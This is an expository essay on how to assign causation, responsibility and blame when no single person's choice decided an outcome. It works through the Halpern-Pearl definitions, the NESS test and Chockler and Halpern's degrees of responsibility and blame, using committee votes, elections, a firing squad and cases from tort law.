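# Responsibility and Blame When No Single Agent's Choice Was Decisive

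## How a choice that changed nothing can still be a cause

Groups often bring about outcomes that no single member's choice decided. Suppose all eleven members of a committee vote for a measure that will harm people outside the committee. The measure needs only six votes, so each member can truthfully say that it would have passed without him. His voting no would only have changed the result from 11–0 to 10–1. If this shows that one member didn't cause the harm, it shows the same for all of them, even though the committee plainly caused it. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have all worked on this puzzle because it is a problem for the usual test of causation, which is whether the outcome would have happened without the person's action.

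The usual way to decide whether an act caused an outcome is the *but-for test*, which counts the act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the idea back to David Hume in 1748 and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort, the law of civil wrongs. According to Robertson (2009), a court applies the test by imagining that the defendant had acted just carefully enough not to be negligent, with everything else unchanged, and asking whether the victim would probably have escaped the injury.

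The but-for test gives the wrong result for the committee. If the first member had voted no and nothing else had changed, the measure would still have passed 10–1, so by this test his vote was not a cause. The same is true of the other ten. Had the vote been 6–5, each of the six supporters would have been *pivotal*, meaning that a change in his choice alone would have changed the outcome, and all six votes would have counted as causes. It is odd that five extra supporters should turn six causes into none. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, reject the but-for criterion as inadequate while granting that it dominates philosophy, law and economics, and Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, calls it "painfully inadequate" as a general definition.

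How well the but-for test works depends on how the acts combine. The committee is a case of *overdetermination*, in which more agents act than the outcome needs, so no single choice is pivotal. Another case is two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where either match alone would burn down the whole forest. In *preemption*, one act brings about the outcome before a second act, also sufficient, can do so, as when two fires advance on a house and one reaches it first. The but-for test does not count the fire that burned the house as a cause, though Halpern and Pearl observe in *Causes and Explanations* (2013, first published in 2001) that many juries would have no trouble identifying it. The test works well for *joint necessity*. If the forest burns only when both matches are dropped, either arsonist could have prevented the fire by not dropping a match, so both are causes.

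### A fire written as equations

To do better than the but-for test, Halpern and Pearl first needed an exact way of writing down what depends on what. They used *structural causal models*. Such a model is a set of variables, with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. Halpern explains them with a forest fire that has two possible sources. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, let MD be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and let FF be 1 if there is a forest fire. If either source is enough, the equation for the fire is

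FF = max(L, MD).

The equals sign assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left, as in a computer program. Lightning sets FF to 1, but a fire started by a volcano does not make it true that lightning struck.

Halpern uses a background variable U, which the model takes as given, to determine whether lightning strikes (L = U₁) and whether the arsonist drops a match (MD = U₂). A setting of U is called a *context*, and it fixes what actually happened. In the context (1, 1), lightning strikes, the arsonist drops a match and the forest burns. Variables like U, whose values come from outside the model, are *exogenous*, and those with equations of their own are *endogenous*. Halpern considers only models without feedback, so given a context, one can solve the equations in order and get a single answer.

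An *intervention* replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. The notation [MD ← 0](FF = 1) means that there would still be a fire if something stopped the match from falling. In the context (1, 1), both that formula and [L ← 0](FF = 1) are true, so neither the arsonist nor the lightning is a cause under the but-for test. But [L ← 0, MD ← 0](FF = 0) is also true, which means that there would be no fire if both were absent. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both sources, the equation becomes FF = min(L, MD), and either intervention alone prevents the fire.

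Halpern and Pearl define causes with a model that already contains causal equations. They answer the worry that this is circular by distinguishing general causal knowledge from specific causal claims. The equations carry general knowledge, such as that lightning can start forest fires, and the definition uses it to pick out the causes of a particular fire. Halpern and Pearl do not claim to reduce causation to something else.

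The choice of variables matters a great deal, though, because only endogenous variables can be causes. If the modeller leaves oxygen in the background, it cannot be a cause of the fire, but someone who studies fires on Mount Everest would probably give it its own variable. Halpern counts this dependence on the model as an advantage, because people who disagree about a cause can then see that they disagree about the model. That is fair, but some disputes will then continue as disputes about which model to use. For the committee, the natural model has eleven variables X₁ to X₁₁, one per vote, each 1 for yes and 0 for no, and an outcome O that equals 1 when at least six votes are yes.

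### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The but-for test fails here because it requires that nothing else be changed, and Halpern and Pearl drop that requirement. On their account (the *HP definition*), a choice is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some permitted *contingency*, which is a supposed change to other variables. Suppose five of the first member's colleagues had voted no. The count would have been 6–5, and his vote would have decided it. His vote is therefore a cause of the measure's passing, and by the same reasoning so is each of the other ten votes.

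In full, the original definition has three conditions. X = x is a cause of an outcome φ in the model M and context u if:

- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. Both the supposed cause and the outcome really happened.
- **AC2.** One can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z (which contains X) and W, and find values x′ for X and w′ for W, such that
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ, and
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z] φ for every subset Z′ of the variables in Z other than X, where z stands for the values these variables actually had.
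- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The symbol "⊨" means that the formula on its right is true in the given model and context, and "¬φ" means that the outcome does not occur. Z contains the variables on the route by which X produces the outcome. W contains the variables off that route, and setting them to w′ is the contingency. Condition AC2(a) applies the but-for test in that contingency instead of in the actual world. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, if dropping a match caused the fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also have caused it. Eiter and Lukasiewicz, and independently Hopkins, later proved that a cause under this definition is always a single variable's value.

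In the committee example, X₁ is the supposed cause, W consists of X₂ to X₆, and the contingency sets all five of these to 0. If X₁ is also 0, only five yes votes remain and the measure fails, so (a) holds. If X₁ keeps its actual value of 1, there are six yes votes and the measure passes. Returning members 7 to 11 to their actual votes doesn't change this, because they already vote yes in the contingency, so (b) holds.

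Condition (b) is needed because (a) alone would count almost anything as a cause. Suppose the eleventh member votes no and the measure passes 10–1. Now take the contingency in which the other ten all vote no, and change the eleventh member's vote to yes. The measure fails with one vote in its favour, so (a) holds and the lone dissenter counts as a cause of the passage he voted against, even though the ten supposed noes are what defeated the measure. Condition (b) rules this out. It allows a contingency to remove whatever hides a choice's effect, but only if the actual outcome still occurs when the choice is left as it was. Here the measure would have to pass with the ten noes in place and the dissenter voting no, and it does not.

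Condition (b) includes returning variables to their actual values in order to handle preemption. In the example of the two fires and the house, the second fire would burn the house down if the first were absent, so it seems to qualify as a cause. But the model can include a variable for whether the second fire reaches the house while it is still standing, and the actual value of that variable is "no". When the variable is returned to "no", as (b) requires, the house survives, so the second fire fails the test. If the modeller leaves the variable out, nothing distinguishes the two fires and the definition counts both as causes. The stock example of preemption in the literature, two stones thrown at one bottle, works the same way.

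Five members did not vote no, and it is still not obvious why votes they never cast should bear on what the first member did. Halpern and Pearl defend the use of contingencies mainly by showing that it gives the right answer in particular cases, beginning with the two arsonists, and they say it is hard to argue that any definition is the right one.

The definition has also changed twice since. In 2005, after Hopkins and Pearl had found a counterexample, Halpern and Pearl tightened AC2(b) so that the outcome must also hold when only some of the supposed changes are made. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then allowed variables to be held fixed only at the values they actually had. Under this version, a single yes in a lopsided vote is part of a cause but no longer a cause on its own. All three versions count anything that passes the but-for test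 as a cause.

### The NESS test

Legal scholars had reached the same verdict on the committee without supposing that anybody voted differently. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described the idea, and the legal theorist Richard Wright developed it in the 1980s into the *NESS test*. The test counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome. Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) puts this more formally. A is a cause of B if there is a set S of events that all occurred, including A, such that S is sufficient for B but S without A is not.

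The measure needed six votes to pass and received eleven. Each supporter therefore belongs to a set of six yes votes that is enough to pass the measure, but would not be enough without his vote. Wright's test leaves the other five yes votes out of the set, even though they were cast. Halpern and Pearl instead suppose that those five people had not voted yes, so they consider the same six votes.

The weak point in Wright's account is the word "sufficient". Halpern complains that Wright never defines it. In Halpern's example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for her death, and the drinking alone does not, so Claire's act counts as a cause even though the bullet killed Pamela. Wright answers that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison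 took effect, which she was not. Halpern replies that if she was not alive by then, she was already dead, so adding this condition does not make the set any more sufficient for her death.

Wright avoids this problem by distinguishing *causal* sufficiency from logical implication. The conditions must make up the complete "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part is the outcome. Beckers argues that a structural equation can serve as such a law, and that we can therefore write the NESS test in the same kind of model that Halpern and Pearl use, despite Wright's scepticism about the formalism. That seems right to me, at least for votes, because the majority rule already determines which sets of votes are sufficient.

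### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

All eleven members are causes, but this does not settle whether any of them did wrong or owes anyone compensation. *Causal* responsibility concerns only whether, and how far, a choice contributed to an outcome. *Moral* responsibility concerns whether the person deserves criticism for it, and *legal* responsibility concerns whether a court will hold the person accountable for it. The three often differ. A child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father is a cause of the death on any of the tests above, but hardly anyone would call the child culpable.

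Courts also separate causation from responsibility. John Gardner's entry on causation in the law for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a two-stage inquiry into "cause-in-fact" and then "proximate cause", with the second stage limiting how far responsibility extends. According to a FindLaw reference entry, liability falls on only some of the acts that contributed to an injury, those judged close enough to it on normative grounds. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, also distinguishes natural causation from legal responsibility, and both from the question of who finally pays.

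In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern treat causation as a matter of degree. They give a cause the value 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of changes that makes it pivotal. They acknowledge that legal practice differs. In American tort law, a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury, and under joint and several liability the victim can recover the whole sum from whichever of them can afford it. Chockler and Halpern also discuss a case from Hart and Honoré in which A throws a lighted cigarette into the bracken near a forest and B, just as the fire is about to go out, deliberately pours oil on it. Hart and Honoré hold that only B caused the forest fire. Chockler and Halpern hold that the answer depends on the model, and that A is also a cause if B would not have started a fire without seeing A's.

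Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and possible alternative actions out of their definitions, though both seem necessary for moral questions. They give the example of Harry Truman, who in their sense was without question partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether dropping the bombs was morally reprehensible also depends on what else he could have done and what would have happened then. Similarly, a committee member who voted yes out of malice would get the same degree of responsibility as one who voted yes because he feared a worse measure. Chockler and Halpern themselves suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

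## An election won 11–0

Chockler and Halpern begin with an election in which Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. The election has the same structure as the committee's vote, so under the original HP definition each of the eleven voters is a cause of the victory. Had Mr B won 6–5, each of his six supporters would also have been a cause. Chockler and Halpern think that a voter in the close election bears more responsibility than a voter in the lopsided one, but a definition that only sorts choices into causes and non-causes cannot capture this difference. Their *degree of responsibility* does so by measuring how much else would have had to be different for the voter to be pivotal.

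Take a choice X = x and an outcome φ in a model M and context u. Chockler and Halpern write the choice's degree of responsibility as dr((M, u), (X = x), φ) and define it by two cases:

- If the choice did not cause the outcome, its degree is 0.
- If it did, its degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of variables in W that must take values other than their actual ones for condition AC2 to hold.

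To satisfy AC2, one divides the variables into Z and W and supposes values for those in W. There are usually several ways to do this. For each, Chockler and Halpern count the variables in W whose supposed value differs from the actual one, and k is the lowest count. They do not count the change to X itself. If the choice was already pivotal, nothing else has to change, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.

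### Five changes and no fewer

The model is the same as for the committee, except that Xᵢ is now 1 if voter i votes for Mr B and 0 if she votes for Mr G, and O is 1 if Mr B wins. As with the committee, both parts of AC2 hold for voter 1 once voters 2 to 6 have switched to Mr G. Mr B then wins 6–5 with her vote and loses 5–6 if she switches too, so k is at most 5.

Four changes are too few. If four of the other voters switch to Mr G, Mr B wins 7–4 with voter 1's vote, 6–4 without it, and 6–5 if she votes for Mr G. He wins whatever she does, so (a) fails. This is true whichever four switch, and with fewer than four his lead is larger.

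Directly changing the only other variable, the outcome O, does not help. If the contingency fixes O at 0, Mr B loses even when voter 1 supports him, which violates (b). If it fixes O at 1, he wins even when she doesn't, which violates (a). So k is exactly 5, and voter 1's degree of responsibility is 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6. The same reasoning applies to each of the other ten voters.

There are 252 ways to choose the five voters who switch, but the degree of responsibility depends only on how many must switch. The 2005 version of the HP definition gives the same answer, because Mr B still wins when only some of the five switch.

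### How the margin changes the number

The calculation works for any majority vote between two options. Let n be an odd number of voters, let m = (n + 1)/2 be the smallest majority, and let y be the number of votes the winner received. One supporter becomes pivotal once enough of the others have switched to bring the winner down to m votes. So k = y − m, the number of votes beyond the bare majority, and each supporter's degree is

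1/(y − m + 1).

For a 6–5 vote, k = 6 − 6 = 0 and the degree is 1. For a 1001–0 vote, m is 501 and k is 500, so the degree is 1/501, as Chockler and Halpern also report. With eleven voters the possible results are these:

| Result | Votes beyond the majority (k) | Each supporter's degree | Sum over supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
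| 9–2 | 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| 10–1 | 4 | 1/5 | 2 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |

In an election, k is easy to find because it does not matter which supporters switch. Other models may require a search through many combinations of changes. Chockler and Halpern's general algorithm finds the degree of responsibility by binary search, halving the range of possible values at each step. But each step requires solving a problem at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

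The last column of the table shows that the degrees are not shares of a fixed total. Suppose the committee's measure causes a loss of £600,000, and a court makes each supporter pay his degree of responsibility times the loss. After an 11–0 vote, each of the eleven pays £100,000, and the victims receive £1.1 million. After a 6–5 vote, each of the six pays the full £600,000, and the victims receive £3.6 million. Dividing each degree by the sum of the degrees would turn them into shares. But since all the supporters have the same degree, each share would just be one over the number of supporters, or 1/11 after an 11–0 vote and 1/6 after a 6–5 vote. A voter in the 6–5 election would then have a larger share only because fewer people split the total.

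The degrees are not probabilities either, although they lie between 0 and 1. Halpern remarks that the degree "does not act like probability at all". The calculation takes the votes and the majority rule as known, so it involves no uncertainty. Given an 11–0 result, the chance that voter 1 decided the election is zero, not one in six. Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, the degree of blame, for a voter who does not yet know how the others will vote.

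Mr G's supporters always have 0 responsibility for Mr B's win. Part (b) of AC2 rules them out as causes, just as it ruled out the committee's lone dissenter, because switching a vote from Mr G to Mr B can never make Mr B lose.

This argument depends on there being only two options. Halpern reports a counterexample from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood in which a candidate wins 17–2. With only two candidates, the runner-up's two supporters are not causes of the winner's victory. Suppose there is also a third candidate, who gets no votes, so that the result is 17–2–0. If eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, the result would have been 9–2–8. If one of the runner-up's supporters had then done the same, the winner would have been tied 9–9 with the third candidate. Under the original and updated definitions, therefore, a vote for the runner-up helped to cause the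 winner's victory, merely because a third name was on the ballot. Measuring the degree of responsibility doesn't solve the problem, because people who voted on opposite sides get almost the same number. A vote for the runner-up becomes decisive after eight other changes and gets 1/9, while a vote for the winner needs seven and gets 1/8.

The table also implies that a supporter's degree of responsibility depends on how others vote. If one opponent in a 6–5 vote changes sides, the original six supporters drop from 1 to 1/2, though none of them has done anything different. A committee member who wants a harmful measure to pass can therefore lower his own degree by persuading a colleague to vote for it too. The lower degree correctly describes how much the outcome depended on his vote, but treating it as his degree of guilt would be perverse, since he has now done more to get the measure passed.

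### The modified definition

Halpern's definition of 2015 deals with Livengood's case by allowing much less to change. When people argue that the first of two stones broke a bottle and the second did not, he observes, they point to what actually happened, which is that the first stone hit it. His modified definition therefore lets one hold variables at their actual values but not suppose other values for them. AC2 becomes a single condition: there is a set W of variables, with actual values w, and there are other values x′ for the supposed cause X, such that

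(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

Part (b) is no longer necessary, because when X and everything in W have their actual values, the outcome occurs, as it actually did. X may now stand for several variables, and AC3 again excludes any that are not needed.

Under this definition, voter 1 is not a cause of the 11–0 victory. If she alone switches, Mr B still wins 10–1, whether the other ten votes follow their equations or are held at 1. He wins 6–5 if five voters switch together and loses 5–6 if six do, so every set of six votes is a cause, and no smaller set is. A set of seven is not a cause, because one of its members is superfluous. There are 462 sets of six, and voter 1 belongs to 252 of them. This matches the earlier count of 252 because each of these sets consists of her and five others whose switching would have made her pivotal.

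Halpern calls each member of such a set *part of a cause*, and he suggests that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes. He proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older versions. The reverse does not hold. In the 17–2–0 election, the runner-up's supporters were causes only because one could suppose that eight other people had voted differently. The modified definition forbids this, so they are no longer causes, and the third name on the ballot makes no difference. Halpern says that any ten of the winner's supporters are a cause here. The number should be eight, since eight defections already turn 17–2 into 9–10, and AC3 then excludes any larger set.

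One advantage of the change is that the 6–5 and 11–0 elections now differ in what caused the result, before anyone computes a degree of responsibility. In the 6–5 election each supporter's vote is a cause by itself, while in the 11–0 election only groups of six votes are causes. Halpern makes the same point about the forest fire. Under the older definitions, the lightning and the match are separate causes whether the fire needs both or only one. Under the modified definition, they are separate causes only if the fire needs both. The drawback is that a member of the unanimous committee can again truthfully say that his vote did not cause the harm. He must still admit that it was part of a cause, which he would not have to do under the but-for test.

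This raises a problem for the degree of responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern define as 0 for anything that is not a cause. With the modified definition of cause, all eleven voters would get 0, which is the original puzzle again. The natural fix is to assign degrees to parts of causes as well, so that a vote's degree is one over the size of the smallest cause it belongs to. In the 11–0 election that cause has six members, so each voter again gets 1/6. The other values in the table also stay the same, because the smallest cause always has k + 1 members (one vote at 6–5, two at 7–4, and so on). The fix matters because Halpern's book presents the modified definition as his best, according to BSPS's *Actual Causality*, a review from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science.

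### The same vote in other models

The figure of 1/6 also depends on how one models the election. Chockler and Halpern show this by replacing the eleven voter variables with two. X₁ is still voter 1's vote, and Y lists the votes of the other ten. Changing Y from ten votes for Mr B to five for each candidate now counts as one change, however many people it involves. So k is 1, and voter 1's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2. The other ten together have degree 1, because a change in Y alone can defeat Mr B. Chockler and Halpern say that suitable weights on the variables would solve the problem in this case, but they take the example mainly as a warning to modellers. The warning is easy to follow for a vote, since each person makes one choice and should have one variable.

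Adding detail to the model can raise the degree of responsibility even further. Halpern discusses a version of the forest fire with extra variables that record whether lightning alone, the match alone or both together started the fire. We can likewise give each winning vote count in the election its own variable. T₁₁ is 1 if Mr B gets exactly eleven votes, T₁₀ is 1 if he gets exactly ten, and so on down to T₆, and he wins if any of these is 1. In the actual election T₁₁ is 1 and T₁₀ is 0. If we hold T₁₀ at 0 and switch voter 1's vote, T₁₁ becomes 0, T₁₀ stays at 0 even though Mr B has ten votes, and he loses. Voter 1 is now a cause by herself, even under the modified definition, and her degree is 1 because no other variable had to change.

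Halpern defends this kind of result in the fire example. He argues that if the modeller included variables for the mechanism, then the mechanism presumably matters, and without the lightning the fire would have come about through a different mechanism. The corresponding claim for the election is that voter 1 was pivotal for Mr B's winning *unanimously*. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether she was responsible for his winning. The contingency is also strange, because ten people vote for Mr B and the count does not show ten. Chockler and Halpern allow a modeller to rule out unreasonable settings like this one, and doing so here returns the degree to 1/6. Using a single variable for the total number of votes also avoids the problem. Halpern considers a measure that needs one vote and gets two, with a machine that adds them up, and each vote is still only part of a cause.

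Ruling out contingencies can also go too far. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern adds a general restriction that a contingency counts only if the world it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. What is normal may depend on what happens often, on what people morally ought to do, or on agreed conventions. He takes it as clear that the 11–0 voters still get 1/6. The answer is less clear for the committee if its members almost never disagree. If normality is judged by frequency, a meeting with five dissenters is less normal than a unanimous one, so the contingency does not count, no vote is a cause, and everyone's degree of responsibility is 0. A habit of voting together would then excuse the whole committee. If normality is judged by morality, the members ought to have rejected a measure that harms outsiders, so a meeting with five dissenters is more normal than what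 happened, and each member gets 1/6. The moral standard is better for this case, but someone has to choose it because the formula does not determine which standard applies.

### Criticality and the 100–99 election

Chockler and Halpern's second thoughts about the name "responsibility" make sense. In the 11–0 election, 1/6 means that Mr B would still have won after losing any five votes, but not after losing any six. The number measures how secure the result was, and "degree of criticality" describes that well.

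They also apply the measure to program verification, in which an engineer checks whether a system meets a specification, for instance that some condition eventually becomes true. If the condition is true in only one state of the system, that state has degree 1, and meeting the specification depends entirely on it. If it is true in three states, each has degree 1/3, and the system can tolerate the failure of any two. An engineer who wants a fault-tolerant system tries to keep every component's degree low. Many low degrees can also be a sign that the system has redundant states or that the specification is incomplete.

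The extra votes in a lopsided election are redundant, like backup components in a machine. But unlike a component, a person who votes for a harmful measure may have done something wrong, even if the measure would have passed without their vote. Whether redundancy excuses the voter is a moral question that a low degree of criticality does not settle.

Chockler and Halpern themselves raise a further difficulty about close votes. Suppose one voter elects Mr B by 1–0, and another is one of a hundred who elect him by 100–99. Both are pivotal, so k is 0 and both have degree 1. Yet the second voter may feel that his responsibility is more diffuse, and Chockler and Halpern imagine him protesting that "I wasn't the only one who voted for him!" The measure doesn't capture this difference, because it depends on how many votes the winner had to spare, not on how many people voted for him. In a 3–0 election,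 each voter has degree 1/2, because one of the others must switch before her vote matters. Oddly, each of these three voters therefore scores half as much as each of the hundred who elected Mr B by 100–99.

These scores are in the right order if responsibility means having been able to prevent the result. Each voter for the winner in the 100–99 election could have prevented it by changing his own vote, just as the lone voter in the 1–0 election could, and he had that power even though ninety-nine other people had it too. No voter in the 3–0 election could have changed the result by changing only his own vote.

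If responsibility means having contributed a share of the outcome, the lone voter and each of the hundred are not equally responsible. On that view, the lone voter did all of the electing and each of the hundred did a hundredth of it, so they should score 1 and 1/100, and each of the three voters should score 1/3. The protesting voter seems to have this second meaning in mind. The degree of responsibility cannot express it, because it gives every pivotal voter a 1 however many there are. Chockler and Halpern do not dispute the protest, but report that Halpern was working with the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa on another definition, based on the Shapley value, to distinguish the two elections.

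## A firing squad with one live round

The degree of responsibility depends only on the facts, even if nobody involved knew them. Chockler and Halpern think blame should also depend on what the agent believed, and they show why with an example they credit to Tim Williamson. Ten excellent marksmen make up a firing squad. One has a live round and the other nine have blanks, but none knows who has the live round. All ten shoot, and the prisoner dies.

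The man with the live round has a degree of responsibility of 1, because the prisoner would have lived if he had not fired. The other nine fired blanks, so theirs is 0. But it would be strange to blame one man fully and the others not at all, since all ten did the same thing with the same information. Each knew when he fired that he had a one in ten chance of killing the prisoner. Chockler and Halpern therefore give each of them a *degree of blame* of 1/10.

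### Responsibility averaged over beliefs

An agent can be uncertain about the facts of the case or about how the world works. A doctor, for instance, may not know whether a patient has high blood pressure, or may not know that a drug is dangerous for people who do. In a structural causal model, the first is uncertainty about the context u and the second is uncertainty about the equations, and so about the model M. Chockler and Halpern call a pair (M, u) a *situation*. An agent's *epistemic state* is the set K of situations he considers possible before he acts, with a probability Pr for each. The degree of blame of setting X to x for an outcome φ is then

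db(K, Pr, X ← x, φ) = Σ dr((M[X ← x], u), X = x, φ) · Pr((M, u)),

where the sum runs over every situation in K, and M[X ← x] is the model M after an intervention that sets X to x. To calculate it, one supposes in each situation that the agent performs the act, finds the act's degree of responsibility there, and multiplies this by the probability of the situation. Situations in which the outcome would not occur add nothing to the total.

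For the firing squad, let B be the number of the marksman with the live round, let Sᵢ be 1 if marksman i shoots, and let the prisoner die if marksman B shoots. Marksman 1 considers the ten possible values of B equally likely. His shot has degree of responsibility 1 if B = 1 and 0 otherwise, so his degree of blame is 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10. If he instead assigns probability pᵢ to marksman i having the live round, then marksman i's degree of blame, given those probabilities, is pᵢ.

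This works only if the modeller makes B a background variable, so that the loading of the rifles is fixed. If B is endogenous, the original HP definition allows a contingency in which the live round is in a different rifle. A man who fired a blank would then be pivotal after one change and have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, so each marksman's degree of blame would be 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 1/2 = 0.55.

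The intervention in the formula also matters, because an agent who has not yet acted may think it possible that he won't. In Halpern's example, someone considers three forest fires equally likely. In the first, lightning strikes and the arsonist drops no match. In the second, lightning strikes and he drops a match, and either would have been enough. In the third, both happen and the fire needs both. Halpern gives the match degrees of responsibility of 0, 1/2 and 1, which average to 1/2. That average is right for an onlooker who doesn't know whether the arsonist dropped a match. Under the formal definition, however, he is assumed to drop it in all three situations. The first then becomes the same as the second, the degrees are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and his degree of blame is 2/3.

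Since responsibility depends on the facts and blame on the agent's beliefs, one can be 1 while the other is 0. Suppose marksman 1 has the live round but is certain that he has a blank. His degree of responsibility is 1 and his degree of blame is 0. If marksman 2 has the live round but marksman 1 is certain that he has it himself, marksman 1's degree of responsibility is 0 and his degree of blame is 1. A child who kills his father by poking at a gun's trigger is a more realistic example of responsibility without blame. He may not have considered it possible that anyone would be hurt. Chockler and Halpern add that the child surely had no intention of killing his father, so the agent's epistemic state captures a little of what people mean by intention.

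### What the doctor believed, should have believed and learned later

A marksman should not be able to escape blame by convincing himself that he has a blank. Chockler and Halpern's definition does not prevent this, because it accepts any epistemic state as input and someone has to choose which one to use. They discuss three options, using the example of a doctor whose patient had high blood pressure and died from a drug that is dangerous for people with that condition. The medical literature documents the danger well, but the doctor did not know of it and did not check the patient's blood pressure.

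If we judge the doctor by what he actually believed before the treatment, his degree of blame is 0, because he did not think the drug could cause death.

One can instead calculate the doctor's degree of blame from what he should have believed. A lawyer might argue that he should have known about the danger and tested for it, which would make his degree of blame high. The exact degree depends on how much he should have found out. Suppose that 30 in 100 such patients have high blood pressure and that the drug kills all of them and nobody else. The doctor's degree of blame is 0.3 if all he should have done was read the literature, and 1 if he should also have tested the patient.

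Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also prefer this second standard for a doctor who is too lazy to read the warnings he has received, and for a driver who drinks several bottles of beer, thinks an accident unlikely and runs over a pedestrian. In both cases the agent's own estimate of the risk is part of what he did wrong, so it would be odd to let it reduce his blame.

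The third possibility is to use what the doctor believes after the death. He may still think something else killed the patient, but he will probably consider the drug a more likely cause than he did before, which raises his degree of blame. Similarly, if the marksmen in the firing squad never learn anything more, each man's degree of blame stays at 1/10. If an inspection shows that five particular rifles held blanks, the degree of blame for each of the other five men rises to 1/5. Once they know who had the live round, each man's degree of blame equals his degree of responsibility.

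Chockler and Halpern, citing Hart and Honoré, report that different legal theories have considered all three epistemic states relevant to responsibility. Halpern connects the first with intent and the second with liability. The Court of Appeal's decision in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) shows how the second differs from the third. A hospital stored glass ampoules of anaesthetic in a sterilising fluid, which was normal procedure. The fluid got in through cracks too small to see, and two patients who received the anaesthetic were left permanently paralysed. The court found no breach of duty, because nobody knew at the time that an anaesthetic could become contaminated in this way. The hospital's degree of blame would be high if judged by what people learned afterwards, but it is 0 when judged by what the hospital should have known at the time, which agrees with the court's decision.

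Courts do not usually assign probabilities to decide what a doctor should have known. Under the *Bolam* principle, which *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992) quotes in Lord Scarman's words, a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepted as proper at the time, even if other doctors follow a different one. Suppose one responsible group of doctors tests every patient's blood pressure before giving the drug and another does not. The doctor who skipped the test has a degree of blame of 1 by the first group's standard and at most 0.3 by the second's. He is not negligent under *Bolam*, so a court does not have to choose between the two numbers.

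The third epistemic state is more useful for deciding who should pay for a loss. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs $300. In their model, 20 people in 100 would catch a cold anyway, 10 would catch one only if Joe sprays, and 70 would not catch one either way. Before anyone falls ill, Joe's degree of blame is therefore 1/10. Once Glenn has a cold, he must be one of the first 30, and the probability that he is one of the 10 who needed the insecticide is 1/3. Joe's degree of blame is now 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. (As with the live round, Glenn's susceptibility has to be a background variable.)

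The $100 is fair on average. If Joe pays it in the 30% of cases where Glenn catches a cold, his expected payment is $30, which equals the expected cost his spraying adds. If he paid only a tenth of the $300 each time, he would pay $9 on average and have too little reason to stop. According to FindLaw, many economic discussions of causation in tort rest on the same distinction between prospective (*ex ante*) and retrospective (*ex post*) causation.

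When several people are involved, each may have known something different. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes an attempt to quantify blame in the case of Baby P., a child who died from continuous abuse and neglect that social services and an examining doctor had missed. Chockler argues that blame is useful in legal cases for representing what each party knew or should have known, even though the law does not follow these definitions of causation and blame. She sees no natural use for blame in verifying computer systems, where engineers know both the model and the property they are checking.

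### Voting without knowing the count

A voter usually doesn't know how the others will vote, so her degree of blame can differ from the degree of responsibility she has once the votes are in. Suppose that voter 1 on the committee votes yes, that she thinks each of the other ten will independently vote yes with probability p, and that the measure needs six votes. If j of the others vote yes, the measure gets j + 1 votes. It passes if j is at least 5, and it then has j − 5 votes to spare, so voter 1's degree of responsibility is 1/(j − 4). Her degree of blame is the sum, for j from 5 to 10, of

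P(j yes votes among the ten)/(j − 4).

If p = 0.5, each of the 1,024 ways the other ten can vote is equally likely. Five of them vote yes in 252 of these, six in 210, seven in 120, eight in 45, nine in 10 and all ten in 1. So her degree of blame is

(252/1 + 210/2 + 120/3 + 45/4 + 10/5 + 1/6)/1,024 = 0.401.

Her *pivot probability*, the chance that her vote decides the outcome, is only the first term, 252/1,024 = 0.246. For other values of p the results are:

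| p | Chance that the measure passes if she votes yes | Pivot probability | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 0.0016 |
| 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.103 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.623 | 0.246 | 0.401 |
| 0.7 | 0.953 | 0.103 | 0.379 |
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.0015 | 0.210 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.167 |

In the last row she is certain that everyone else will vote yes, so her degree of blame is 1/6, the same as her degree of responsibility after an 11–0 vote.

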